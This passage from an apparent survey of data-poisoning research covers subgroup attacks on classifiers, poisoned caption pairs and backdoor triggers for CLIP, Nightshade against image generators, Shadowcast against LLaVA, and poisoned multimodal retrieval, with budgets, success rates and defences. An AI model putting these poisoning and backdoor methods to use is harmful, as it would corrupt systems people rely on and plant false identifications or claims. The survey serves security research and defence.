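Testing attacks on new photographs of the target object has not become standard in later research. *SAGE* (October 2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, still defines targeted attacks as those that make a model misclassify "specific test instances". The three attacks it considers are feature collision, *Bullseye Polytope* and gradient matching. A defence that stops an attack on one exact image may also stop an attack on an object across photographs, but researchers would need to test that separately.

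Other work uses physical objects as backdoor triggers. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong study natural objects that activate a backdoor when they appear in a scene. Such an object makes the model mislabel whatever it appears with, as the sunglasses did for Chen, Liu and colleagues. In the car experiments, by contrast, the model mislabels the object itself.

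Research on faces also focuses on backdoors. *From Detection to Correction* (2025), which proposes a defence for face-recognition systems, describes an earlier clean-label attack that hides the features of the attacker's face in a photograph of the victim. This is close to the security-desk scenario in *Poison Frogs!*. An experiment supporting that scenario would have to make the poison from some photographs of a person and test it on new photographs of the same person, without glasses or any other trigger. Few, if any, such tests have been published.

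The car results make such an attack on a face more plausible than it was when the only evidence came from a single file. However, face-recognition systems learn to separate people who look alike, which is a much finer distinction than between a car and a frog. The person may also have aged or grown a beard by the time the camera takes the picture.

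## A whole class or subgroup of images

An attacker who wants a bird identification app to mislabel every sparrow needs a poison that works on sparrow photos they have never seen. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) gave the first formal definition of such attacks, which includes the filter function $F$ that Gupta and colleagues later adopted.

They argue that these attacks are more realistic than exact-image and backdoor attacks, because the attacker needs neither a copy of the query image nor control over it.

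In these experiments, the attacker can add training images but can't change the victim's own, and doesn't know which images those are. The attacker has a separate collection of similar images, enough computing power to train a comparable model and, in most of the tests, knowledge of the victim's network design. The attacker also mislabels the added images, so this isn't clean-label poisoning, and anyone who looked at the images would see that the labels are wrong. An outsider can choose the labels when they are captions on the outsider's own web page, as with models trained on image-caption pairs, but not when a company pays people to label its pictures.

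### Choosing the subgroup

Jagielski and colleagues define a subgroup as a set of inputs that are close together under some distance measure. In their FeatureMatch method, the attacker targets all images whose annotations have certain values, such as a particular age and race in a collection of face portraits. This suits an attacker who already has a group in mind.

ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker trains a surrogate model on their own images and compresses the features it computes for each image to ten numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the images into 100 clusters. The attacker picks one cluster, and $F(x)=1$ for any image $x$ that lies closer to that cluster's centre than to any other.

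Clusters based on the surrogate's last layer were much easier to attack than clusters based on raw pixels. On CIFAR-10, the average damage to the five worst-hit clusters was 32.7% with the last layer and 18.7% with pixels. The network already treats images with similar last-layer features alike, so what it learns from some of them probably carries over to the rest. But the clusters may not match any group a person would name. In the face data, one cluster contained mostly older white men, while another mixed bearded men with darker-skinned men and possibly some white men in dim light.

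### Making the poison and measuring the damage

The basic attack is label flipping. If the subgroup has $m$ images, the attacker takes $\alpha m$ images of the same kind from their own collection, gives them all one wrong label and adds them to the training data. At $\alpha=1$, there is one poisoned image for every genuine one.

Let $f_c$ be a model trained on clean data and $f_p$ one trained on the poisoned data. The target damage is

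$$T=\Pr[f_p(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=1]-\Pr[f_c(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=1],$$

and the collateral damage is the same difference for images outside the subgroup:

$$C=\Pr[f_p(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=0]-\Pr[f_c(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=0].$$

Jagielski and colleagues measure both on held-out images. Target damage counts any wrong label, so it is an easier standard to meet than a success rate that counts only the attacker's chosen label.

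When the victim trained only the last layer of a face classifier, adjusting the poison's pixels with Koh and Liang's influence functions raised the average damage to ten subgroups from 8.4% to 38.6%, but each attack took 5.4 hours. When the victim trained all layers, influence functions were too slow to use and a faster approximation lowered the damage from 23.5% to 18.2%, so plain mislabelling was the best attack tested.

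### Results on objects and faces

For CIFAR-10, the victim trained on 25,000 images and the attacker had another 25,000. One victim network was VGG-16, pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned in every layer. The other was a small network trained from scratch. The table gives the target damage for the worst-hit of the 100 clusters.

| Network | Clusters | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ | Average cluster size |
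|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Worst-hit | 42.6% | 73.8% | 74.2% | 144 |
| VGG-16 | Five worst-hit | 29.4% | 61.6% | 62.7% | 181 |
| VGG-16 | Ten worst-hit | 20.6% | 51.8% | 51.1% | 176 |
| Small network | Worst-hit | 23.6% | 34.8% | 53.5% | 127 |
| Small network | Five worst-hit | 16.3% | 32.7% | 48.0% | 121 |
| Small network | Ten worst-hit | 13.6% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 112 |

The 74% result required poisoning equal to only 0.5% to 0.6% of the training set. Jagielski and colleagues give the number as 126 images in their introduction, but the average cluster size in their results implies about 144.

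But they ranked the clusters by the damage measured on the test images, so 74% is the best result among 100 clusters. An attacker who must choose a cluster in advance should expect a lower figure. A cluster of that size would contain only about 60 of the 10,000 test images, so luck may also have raised the top result.

Knowledge of the victim's network mattered more than extra poison. When the attacker formed the clusters with ResNet-50 instead of the victim's network, damage to the five worst-hit clusters at $\alpha=1$ fell from 61.6% to 15.7%. With those clusters, quadrupling the poison from $\alpha=0.5$ to $\alpha=2$ made almost no difference.

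When the target is this narrow, an attack with a low collateral rate can still cause more errors outside the target than inside it. Collateral damage on VGG-16 averaged 1.3%. If the five worst-hit clusters are as common in the test set as in training, each has about 72 test images, and the attack newly misclassifies about 45 of them. But 1.3% of the other 9,928 images is 129, nearly three times as many, though some of those errors may come from ordinary variation between training runs.

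The face experiments used a gender classifier trained on 7,000 portraits from the UTKFace dataset. Adding 29 poisoned images, or 0.4% of the training set, raised the error rate in one cluster by 50 percentage points. Among the annotated groups, accuracy fell most for people aged 60 or over in a category that included Latino and Middle Eastern faces. It dropped from 100% to 60% for this group, compared with a fall of 15.2 points for white people aged 30 to 45. The drop to 60% was the same at all three poisoning budgets, which suggests that the group had very few test images.

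Jagielski and colleagues also used clusters to improve an attack on known images. They used *Witches' Brew* with a 1% budget to target 30 images at once. On average, the attack succeeded on 7.2% of the targets when they were drawn at random from one class, and on 13.4% when they came from one cluster. This fits the finding that one poison can work on many views of a car but not on several unrelated pictures.

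### Can a defence be impossible?

Jagielski and colleagues prove that some learning algorithms can't be defended against subgroup attacks. They assume that the data fall into $k$ non-overlapping subgroups, that there are two possible labels, and that the algorithm is given each image's subgroup. The algorithm labels every image in a subgroup with the most common label among that subgroup's training images, ignoring all other images. They call such an algorithm locally dependent.

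The attack targets the smallest of the $k$ subgroups, which has at most $n/k$ of the $n$ training images because it can't be larger than the average. The attacker adds a copy of each image in this subgroup with the opposite label. Each image now appears once with each label, and nothing in the data shows which copy is genuine, so the algorithm can only guess. One more poisoned copy of an image would give its wrong label a majority.

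The attack can be much smaller than $n/k$ if one subgroup is rare. Suppose the smallest subgroup makes up a share $w$ of the population. The training set will then usually contain fewer than $2wn$ images of it, so $2wn$ poisoned copies are enough. With $n=1{,}000$ and $w=1\%$, the attacker needs 20. Jagielski and colleagues say 20 is enough with a probability of at least 99.3%. The standard form of the inequality they use guarantees only about 96%, but this doesn't affect the argument. Gupta and colleagues extend the result to any subgroup. In their version, an attacker who can flip existing labels needs to flip just over half of those in the group.

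Real image classifiers only partly meet these assumptions. Earlier theoretical work showed that nearest-neighbour methods and some linear models are locally dependent, but only suggested that neural networks are too. Jagielski and colleagues note that no subgroup in their experiments fell to 0% accuracy, even with two poisoned images for every genuine one.

The proof also covers only defences that work without human input. A trusted set of carefully labelled images would, as they acknowledge, let a defence tell genuine labels from false ones, but the set would have to include the subgroup under attack. And because the poison in the proof is mislabelled, the theorem doesn't cover clean-label attacks. The result is best read as a limit on automatic data cleaning, because no algorithm can tell genuine labels from false ones when the evidence for each is equal.

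Their tests of existing defences show how this can happen. A method called TRIM repeatedly removes the training images that the model fits worst and retrains on the rest. On the face data at $\alpha=2$, it eliminated the 48% damage to one subgroup, but damage to another rose from 24% to 26%. When poisoned images outnumber genuine ones, the model may fit the poison, and TRIM then removes the genuine images as errors. A second defence, activation clustering, found every poisoned image in a test at $\alpha=1$, but it also discarded so much good data (25.7% of the training set in all) that target damage fell only from 22.2% to 18.8%.

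### Which subgroups resist

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) asked why some subgroups are harder to attack than others. They used linear classifiers on artificial two-dimensional data and census records, not images. For each subgroup, they looked for the smallest amount of poison, as a share of the clean training set, that would make the model misclassify half of that subgroup.

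Most subgroups were easy to attack when the two classes overlapped heavily. In one such dataset, the hardest subgroup illustrated required poison equal to 3.5% of the training data. The amount of poison needed varied far more when the classes were well separated, from about 5% to almost 36% within a single dataset.

A subgroup's size did not predict its resistance, and neither did the clean model's accuracy on it. What did was the gap

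$$\min_{\theta:\;\mathrm{err}_P(\theta)\ge 1/2} L(\theta)\;-\;L(\theta_c),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the clean training data, $\theta_c$ are the clean model's parameters, and $\mathrm{err}_P$ is the error rate on the subgroup $P$. The gap measures how much worse a model must fit the genuine data in order to misclassify half of the subgroup. Rose and colleagues estimated it from a set of candidate models, since they couldn't search all of them.

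A subgroup at the edge of its class has a small gap, because the boundary can move past it without affecting much else. The gap is large when a subgroup is surrounded by similar images with the same label, because any boundary that misclassifies the subgroup also misclassifies its neighbours, and training on their genuine examples moves the boundary back. Sparrows might be hard to attack for this reason if the classifier has learned from images of many other small brown birds, all labelled "bird".

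The gap is difficult to predict from a description of the group. In the census data, Rose and colleagues compared two similarly sized groups of women in clerical jobs, both of which the clean model classified perfectly. The group recorded as "not in family" required poison equal to 7% of the training data, while the group recorded as "unmarried" required only 2%.

Gupta and colleagues trained three ResNet models to classify 162,770 celebrity portraits by gender, and tested poisoning against subgroups annotated by hair colour, age, skin tone, beard and build. The smallest subgroups, with a few hundred images each, lost only about 9 percentage points of accuracy on average. The largest subgroups were vulnerable on all three networks. Results for mid-sized subgroups varied more between networks. At $\alpha=2$, poisoning did 22% more damage on average to the largest network than to the smallest,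 but at $\alpha=1$ there was no difference.

They attribute the vulnerability of large networks to local dependence, meaning that a network with more parameters can memorise a rare group separately and so learn a wrong label for that group alone. They suggest the portraits were harder to attack than their other data because the network must infer a person's age or hair colour from the pixels.

Gupta and colleagues' finding that larger groups are more vulnerable doesn't necessarily contradict Rose and colleagues, because the two papers measure different things. Gupta and colleagues scaled the amount of poison to the size of the group. At $\alpha=2$, they flipped two thirds of the group's labels, which meant about 150 labels (0.09% of the training set) for the smallest group, with 226 portraits, and about 40,000 labels (nearly a quarter of the training set) for the largest, with 60,026. The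 larger groups may have looked more vulnerable only because they received more poison.

Small size alone doesn't protect a group, since the worst-hit CIFAR-10 clusters had under 200 images. But those clusters were based on the network's own features and were the worst-hit of 100, while Gupta and colleagues defined their groups in words. An attacker with a particular group in mind is in the same position as Gupta and colleagues, so the cluster results probably overstate the attacker's chances.

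### Attacks on a whole label

Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, targeted whole classes. In one attack, they tried to make a network misclassify a "victim" class while preserving its performance on the others. They altered images to strengthen the features of their true class, then mislabelled those from the victim class. The network's owner updated an already trained network on a small set of images, half of them poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the network newly misclassified 51.14% of truck test images, compared with 8.01% when Zhao and Lao only flipped the trucks' labels. No other class lost more than 5.27 points. On ImageNet, adding 100 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones made the network newly misclassify 62% of the victim class's test images.

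Their other attack pushes images of every kind into one chosen class. Updating an ImageNet model on a single poisoned image made it assign 85.6% of images from other classes to the chosen one and reduced its accuracy from 74.87% to 6.73%. The attacker chooses the output class but does not target a narrow set of images, and any operator would notice the attack.

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), "class-targeted" means that the attacker alters each training image by pushing its features toward a chosen wrong class. The attack aims to lower the trained model's accuracy on all images, and Zhao and Lao discuss the paper among attacks of that kind. Its results therefore don't measure how well an attacker can target one class.

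### From one car to one bird species

Chen and colleagues provide the closest comparison between targeting an object and targeting a class. They repeated their clean-label car experiment with a bird species as the target, using photographs from CUB-200-2011, which covers 200 species. The attacker had 20 pictures of the species, and the researchers tested the poison on the rest. They kept the same networks, CIFAR-10 training data and 1% budget.

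With their own attack, the success rate for the species was 50.70% on the small network, 61.72% on VGG11, 65.26% on MobileNet-V2 and 71.24% on ResNet-18. On ResNet-18, the rate for a single car was 90.13%. Across the four networks, the rate was 17 to 26 percentage points lower for the species than for the car, even though the attacker had 20 known pictures of the species and only ten of the car. More known pictures generally help, so the gap would probably have been wider with equal numbers.

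Differences between individual birds are a plausible reason for most of the drop. Backgrounds could explain part of it, since wild birds appear in more varied surroundings than cars at a motor show, but another of their experiments suggests that backgrounds matter less than one might expect. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with less poison and smaller changes, the attack worked on 56.16% of held-out car pictures and 54.92% of pictures of household objects in two different scenes, although the attacker had twice as many known pictures of the household objects.

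Chen and colleagues don't give the clean model's error rate for the birds. The clean model almost never gave the cars the attacker's label, but a network trained on CIFAR-10 might misclassify unfamiliar bird photographs more often. If so, the attack would account for only part of the published rate. Still, a 71% success rate on individual birds the attacker had never seen is strong evidence that a clean-label poison can work on a narrow class, at least when the attacker knows the victim's network.

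### The cost of a wide target

A CIFAR-10 class has about 2,500 images in a training set of 25,000, so attacking the whole class by label flipping at $\alpha=1$ would take another 2,500 poisoned images, or 9% of the enlarged set. That is close to the 10–30% that Grosse and colleagues found to be rare in practice. Chen and colleagues needed only 1% poisoned data to attack a bird species, but the amount of poisoned data affected success more for the species than for a car.

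A drop in overall accuracy can reveal an attack on a whole class or subgroup. The drop equals the target's share of the test images multiplied by the fraction of target images that the model newly misclassifies.

| Target | Share of test images | Newly misclassified | Fall in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image in 10,000 | 0.01% | 100% | 0.01 points |
| Worst-hit CIFAR-10 cluster | 0.58% | 73.8% | 0.43 points |
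| CIFAR-10 trucks | 10% | 51.1% | 5.1 points |
| A class attacked at a rate of 70% | 10% | 70% | 7 points |

An operator would easily notice a seven-point fall in accuracy but could mistake a fall of 0.43 points for chance variation, since an accuracy of 92% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.27 points. For the cluster, mistakes outside the target may be easier to notice than those inside it, because a collateral rate of 1.3% lowers overall accuracy by about three times as much as the mistakes inside the target do.

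Checking the accuracy of each class can also miss an attack on a small subgroup. Suppose birds make up 10% of the test images and sparrows make up 2% of the birds. If the model newly misclassifies 71% of the sparrows and nothing else, its accuracy on birds falls by 1.4 points and its overall accuracy by 0.14. The operator would have to measure accuracy on sparrows separately, and may have no reason to choose them over other birds.

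An operator could run the attacker's own clustering on a trusted test set and check every cluster. This would probably reveal the 74% attack, since about 60 test images are plenty to show such a large drop. But it works only if the test set contains the subgroup. When Jagielski and colleagues divided their data into 400 clusters, some clusters had no test images.

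## Models trained on pairs of images and captions

The classifiers in the previous sections learned from a fixed list of labels. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures on the web and the captions that came with them. It consists of an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, networks that each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each training step uses a batch of $N$ pairs, and adjusts both encoders so that every image's embedding moves closer to that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. This is contrastive training. The part of the loss that concerns the images is

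$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\langle f(x_i),g(t_i)\rangle/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\langle f(x_i),g(t_j)\rangle/\tau\big)},$$

where $t_i$ is the caption of image $x_i$, the angle brackets measure similarity and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. A second part does the same for the captions. The trained model can sort pictures into classes it was never explicitly taught. It embeds a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the one closest to the image's embedding. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

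If an attacker posts one photograph of a dog with many false captions that mention basketball, training on each pair moves the photograph's embedding toward that caption's embedding. The captions' other details (a child, a gym, a broken hoop) vary, so their effects mostly cancel out and the photograph's embedding moves mainly toward basketball. If the attacker uses photographs of many different dogs, the images' individual details also tend to cancel out, and the model may learn to associate basketball with dogs in general.

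An attacker can plant such false pairs because developers collect captions in bulk and rarely have anyone read them.

### Three false captions for one image

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested attacks on one image at a time. They chose a random photograph and a random ImageNet class, paired the photograph with captions for that class, and added the pairs to Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3 million captioned web images. They then trained CLIP models from scratch. With three false pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, 40% of the models gave the photograph the chosen label out of 1,000 possible ones. The poisoning did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images by a statistically significant amount.

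The 40% success rate comes from 32 models, so its 95% Wilson interval is about 25% to 57%. On a collection of 15 million pairs, attacks with 15 false pairs succeeded 20% of the time. That is half the success rate with five times as many false pairs, although Carlini and Terzis say the larger collection wasn't much harder to poison.

They point out a difficulty that attacks on ordinary classifiers don't have. Training can fit a false pair by moving either the image's embedding toward the caption's or the caption's toward the image's, and only the first helps this attacker. They therefore used varied captions, since training can move one image's embedding more easily than the embeddings of every caption about basketball.

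The attacker needs a copy of the target image because the poisoned pairs contain that image. Carlini and Terzis assume that the attacker can add a few pairs to the training data but can't control how anyone later uses the model. They suggest finding captions by searching the training data for the class name, or copying the 80 description templates that CLIP uses for zero-shot classification. The exact-image results seem to rely on those templates, because Carlini and Terzis say they stopped assuming that the attacker knows them for their backdoor attacks. They don't discuss who would submit the target image.

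They also tested the models on the same photograph they had planted, so the 40% success rate is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a second photograph of the same dog. To attack any image, they used a small checkerboard patch as a backdoor trigger. This required 300 poisoned pairs, a hundred times as many as the attack on one photograph, and succeeded about 50% of the time. They call backdoors the more potent threat.

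### From a word to a class of pictures

Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, attacked image search, where a user types a description and the system returns the pictures with the closest embeddings. The query is therefore a text. They tested three variants:

- **Attack I** pairs captions about sheep with one photograph of an airplane, so that searches for sheep return that photograph.
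- **Attack II** pairs captions about sheep with various airplane photographs, so that searches for sheep return other airplane photographs too.
- **Attack III** pursues two goals like that of Attack II at once.

Yang and colleagues criticise Carlini and Terzis for neglecting the language side of these models, but not for targeting a single image. Their own Attack I also targets a single image, which is the result the attacker wants for any query describing a sheep. In Carlini and Terzis's attack, the single image is the query and the chosen result is a class.

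They measured success in two ways. Hit@K is the share of queries for which at least one target image appears among the first $K$ results. MinRank is the position of the highest-ranked target image, averaged over the queries. If $Q$ is the set of test queries and $r(q)$ is that position for query $q$,

$$\text{Hit@}K=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\{r(q)\le K\},\qquad \text{MinRank}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} r(q).$$

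They fine-tuned OpenAI's trained CLIP model on poisoned data. For the sheep attacks, they combined Flickr30k with half of PASCAL and poisoned 125 pairs, or 0.08% of the total. They tested on 500 captioned images from the other half of PASCAL. In a second experiment, they used COCO, a larger collection, to link boats to dogs with 1,420 poisoned pairs (0.24%) and tested on 3,900 images.

| Attack | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
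|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: sheep to one airplane photograph | 32.0% | 92.8% | 96.8% | 2.2 |
| II: sheep to airplanes | 28.0% | 86.4% | 93.6% | 2.2 |
| II: boats to dogs | 1.2% | 21.2% | 51.6% | 15.3 |
| II: sheep to airplanes, poisoned and tested on different collections | 36.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 2.0 |

In Attack II, both the test captions and the test images were new to the model, so this is a proper class-level test. The last row shows the strictest test, in which Yang and colleagues poisoned Visual Genome but still tested on PASCAL. They found the sheep and airplanes in Visual Genome by searching for words such as "lamb" and "jet". The attack worked about as well as before. Both collections contain ordinary photographs with short descriptions, so this isn't evidence about medical scans or drawings.

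The boat result is much weaker for a user who looks only at the top picture, which was a dog in 1.2% of searches. On the Flickr and PASCAL data, Attack III reached a Hit@10 of 97.6% for the sheep goal but only 55.2% for a second goal, tying sofas to birds.

Attack II can succeed by changing either the image encoder or the text encoder. With the image encoder frozen, its Hit@10 for sheep was still 91.2%. Changing only the text encoder would not help an attacker who, like Carlini and Terzis, needs the image's own embedding to change.

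### Why 40% and 94% don't compare

The 93.6% in Attack II looks far better than Carlini and Terzis's 40%, but the two figures count different things.

| | Carlini and Terzis | Yang and colleagues, Attack II |
|---|---|---|
| Query | One image the attacker holds | New captions about sheep |
| Success | The chosen label comes first out of 1,000 | Any airplane appears in the first ten results |
| What the rate counts | 32 trained models | 125 captions |
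| Poisoned pairs | 3 (0.0001%) | 125 (0.08%) |
| Victim's training | From scratch | Fine-tuning |
| Success rate | 40% | 93.6% |
| Rate expected by chance | 0.1% | About 40% |

Getting an airplane into the first ten search results is a much easier goal than first place among 1,000 labels, mainly because it happens far more often by chance. The test set contains 25 airplanes among its 500 images, so if the search engine returned the images in random order, at least one airplane would appear in the first ten results about 40% of the time. A clean CLIP model keeps airplanes away from sheep searches, and its Hit@10 without fine-tuning was only 3.2%, so the attack clearly worked. By Hit@1, the stricter measure, Attack II's rate is 28%, and five repetitions averaged 20.8%.

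As shares of the training data, the budgets differ by a factor of nearly 800. Even those shares may be misleading, because the poison's effect also depends on the correctly captioned pairs it competes with. The photograph in the exact-image attack may appear nowhere else in the training data, in which case no true caption counteracts the poison. A word like "sheep" also has genuine pairs. PASCAL's training half has 125 captions for pictures labelled as sheep, the same number as the poisoned pairs, and Flickr30k may contain others.

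### Words that the model barely knows

The training data must also contain genuine examples of the class the attacker wants the model to output. In *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated Carlini and Terzis's backdoor attack on half a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, 500 of them poisoned. The attack succeeded 94% of the time when the chosen class was "street sign" and 96% when it was "ski mask", but only 0% to 0.1% of the time for two dog breeds, Rottweiler and Komondor, and for the lorikeet, a parrot.

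They attribute this to the training data, which contained few pairs about those three animals. The poison tied the trigger to the word "Komondor", but the model had hardly learned what a Komondor looks like. So when they trained a classifier on the model's embeddings of real photographs, nothing connected the trigger to the Komondors in them. Their own attack, CorruptEncoder, uses half of the poison to teach the missing connection by pairing pictures of the animal with its name. This raised the success rates to 57%, 61% and 89%, respectively.

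This was a backdoor experiment, so it doesn't show that exact-image attacks fail for rare words. In zero-shot classification, the label depends on the word's own embedding, so a photograph might be labeled "Komondor" even if the model hasn't learned to recognize the breed. But the weakness matters to an attacker whose victim builds a new classifier from the model's image embeddings.

### Nightshade: every prompt that mentions a dog

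A text-to-image generator also learns from captioned pictures, but its users type a prompt and receive a new image. A class-level attack makes the model draw the wrong thing whenever a prompt mentions a certain concept. Nightshade, a tool artists use to alter their work before posting it, is designed to do this.

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) start from what they call concept sparsity, meaning that few training pairs relate to any one concept. Only about 0.1% of the 600 million pairs in LAION-Aesthetic, a common training set for image generators, mention "dog", and more than 92% of the nouns they counted each appear in fewer than 0.04% of the pairs. The attacker only has to outweigh the pictures related to the targeted concept, not the whole dataset. A rare target therefore helps the attacker, while CorruptEncoder's results suggest that the replacement should be common.

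To make a generator draw cats instead of dogs, an attacker could post cat pictures with captions about dogs. This worked with 500 to 1,000 pairs, but the mismatch is easy to detect. Nightshade hides it in four steps:

1. It selects captions that are strongly about dogs, each with its genuine dog photograph $x$.
2. It asks a public generator for "a photo of a cat" and gets a typical cat picture $x^a$.
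3. It alters the dog photograph by a small $\delta$ so that its features resemble those of the cat picture.
4. It keeps the caption about a dog.

The third step minimises

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x^a)\|_2^2+\alpha\max\big(d(\delta)-p,\,0\big),$$

where $F$ computes the features that the generator learns from, $d$ estimates how visible the change is to a person, $p$ is the limit on that visibility and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for exceeding it. A person still sees a dog with a matching caption, but the generator learns to connect the word "dog" with a cat's features.

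Shan and colleagues updated three existing generators on 100,000 new pairs and trained a fourth from scratch on a million. With 50 poisoned pictures, 70–80% of the images generated for the attacked concept were wrong, and with 200, over 84% were wrong. They counted an image as wrong if a CLIP classifier assigned it to any concept other than the attacked one, even if it wasn't the concept the attacker had chosen. Clean models produced wrong images less than 8% of the time.

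The figure of "fewer than 100" poisoned pictures seems to apply to updates of existing generators rather than to every new model. The existing generators in the experiments had originally been trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, and 100 poisoned pictures were 0.1% of the new data used to update them. For the generator trained from scratch, the poison had to equal about 2% of the genuine pictures related to the concept, so the amount needed grew with the number of those pictures. The large generators had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures. If the same proportion held for training them from scratch, an attacker would need nearly 20,000 poisoned pictures per concept, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiment.

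The attack also worked well on prompts the attacker hadn't chosen. Across more than 300 prompts per concept, including "back view of a dog" and "a dog in the Amazon rainforest", 89–91% of the generated images were wrong after training on 200 poisoned pictures. The attack also affected related words, such as "puppy" and "husky". The table groups concepts by how far their text embeddings are from the poisoned concept's.

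| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Wrong images, 100 poisons | Wrong images, 300 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The attack therefore affects more prompts than those containing the word "dog". A user can't avoid it by choosing a synonym, but the damage to related words also gives the operator more chances to notice it.

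Shan and colleagues also found that attacking 250 concepts at once, with 100 poisoned pictures per concept, ruined a generator's output even for unrelated prompts. Those 25,000 poisoned pictures, alongside 100,000 clean ones, made up a fifth of the data, a far larger share than one attacker is likely to control.

### Shadowcast: new photographs of one person

Vision-language models answer written questions about an uploaded picture. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to make such a model identify any photograph of Donald Trump as Joe Biden. In the terms used for classifiers, this is an object-level attack on a person. They also attacked three wider subjects: a car's engine warning light, junk food and children playing video games.

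Shadowcast works in the opposite direction to Nightshade because the query is a picture. The attacker takes a photograph of Biden, $x_d$, with a caption that names him, and alters it to have the features of a photograph of Trump, $x_o$:

$$\min_{x_p}\;\|F(x_p)-F(x_o)\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x_p-x_d\|_\infty\le\tfrac{8}{255}.$$

Here $F$ is the model's image encoder, and the limit keeps each pixel change below what people usually notice. A person who checks the result, $x_p$, sees Biden with a caption about Biden, but the model receives Trump's features and learns to answer "Joe Biden" to them. This is feature collision with captions in place of labels. As in *Poison Frogs!*, the victim kept the encoder frozen during fine-tuning. The model was LLaVA-1.5, which is open.

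The researchers collected about 200 photographs of each subject for making poison and another 200 for testing. The fine-tuning data had 3,500 clean pairs. After they added 50 poisoned pairs (1.4% of that number), the model named Biden and didn't mention Trump in over 95% of the test photographs of Trump. It identified the engine light as a low-fuel light in over 80% of the test photographs of that light. Scores on two general benchmarks for questions about images hardly changed.

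This is close to the face experiment that was missing for classifiers. But Biden is one of the most photographed people in the world, and all the pictures came from Google's image search, so several may show the same event. The model also wasn't a face-recognition system, and general benchmarks may not reveal whether it now mistakes other men in suits for Biden. The result makes an attack on a famous person plausible, but it is weaker evidence that one would work on someone with twenty pictures online.

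Xu, Yao and colleagues call the attacks on junk food and video games persuasion attacks, because they aim to make the model produce text supporting a false claim, for example that a hamburger with fries is nutritious. They used GPT-3.5 to judge the answers, and it agreed with human raters 99% of the time. The video-game result needs a correction because the clean model already described gaming as good for physical health for about half of the test images. If a poisoned model did so for every image, the attack would account for only about half of its score.

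The attacks still worked when the questions were worded differently. They were weaker when the researchers made the poison using a different vision-language model from the one they attacked, and for one such pair of models, adding more poison didn't steadily strengthen the junk food attack. Three of the four attacks still worked after JPEG compression of the training images.

### Checking captions against pictures

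A model can detect false captions by checking whether each caption matches its picture. Yang and colleagues used a separate clean CLIP model to remove pairs whose embeddings were too far apart. This reduced Attack II's Hit@10 for sheep from 93.6% to 1.6%, while ordinary search worked as well as before. Fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data was about as effective, reducing Hit@10 to 3.2% after 50 training steps. A matching filter should also catch many of Carlini and Terzis's pairs, since a dog with a caption about basketball is just as mismatched. An attack that plants only three pairs would probably fail if the filter removed most of them.

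This kind of filter works much less well when the attacker disguises the poison. Shan and colleagues found that one such filter detected 89% of plainly mismatched pairs but only 47% of Nightshade's, while also rejecting 10% of clean data. Removing the detected pairs lowered the attack's success rate by less than four percentage points. Replacing every caption with one written by another model lowered it by less than six, because the captioning model still described a dog. Further training didn't remove the poison either. A generator poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84% of the time after an update on 200,000 clean pairs. Shan and colleagues developed Nightshade, so they had reason to look for weak defences, but they did assume that the defender knew how it works.

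The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) traces later work on triggers back to Carlini and Terzis, and concludes that defences must examine a model's internal representations as well as labels. Shadowcast shows why that might help. LLaVA-1.5 takes its image encoder from CLIP, so a filter could use CLIP's matching text encoder to compare a poisoned picture's features with its caption. The filter might detect that a picture captioned as Biden has Trump's features, even though a person sees nothing wrong. Xu, Yao and colleagues didn't test any such defence. If it worked, the attacker would face a trade-off, because more filters would also detect poison that transfers to more image encoders.

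## Retrieval systems attacked through one known query

The attacks on CLIP, image generators and LLaVA poisoned the models' training data. An attacker can instead plant false entries in the knowledge base that a vision-language model searches before it answers.

### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of an airliner and asks who developed it. The knowledge base holds pairs of an image and a text, such as encyclopaedia articles with their pictures. A multimodal retrieval-augmented system answers in three steps:

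1. A retriever, usually a relative of CLIP, turns the photograph and the question into one embedding. It has already done the same for every stored pair.
2. The retriever finds the $k$ stored pairs whose embeddings are most similar to the query's.
3. A vision-language model receives the photograph, the question and those $k$ pairs, and writes the answer.

An attacker has to succeed twice, because the retriever must select a planted pair and the model must then accept what it says. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, write this as two conditions. For a query $Q$, genuine pairs $D_i$, planted pairs $P_j$ and the attacker's answer $A$,

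$$\mathrm{Sim}\big(f(Q), f(P_j)\big) > \mathrm{Sim}\big(f(Q), f(D_i)\big)\ \text{ for all } i, j, \qquad \mathrm{VLM}(Q, P_j) = A,$$

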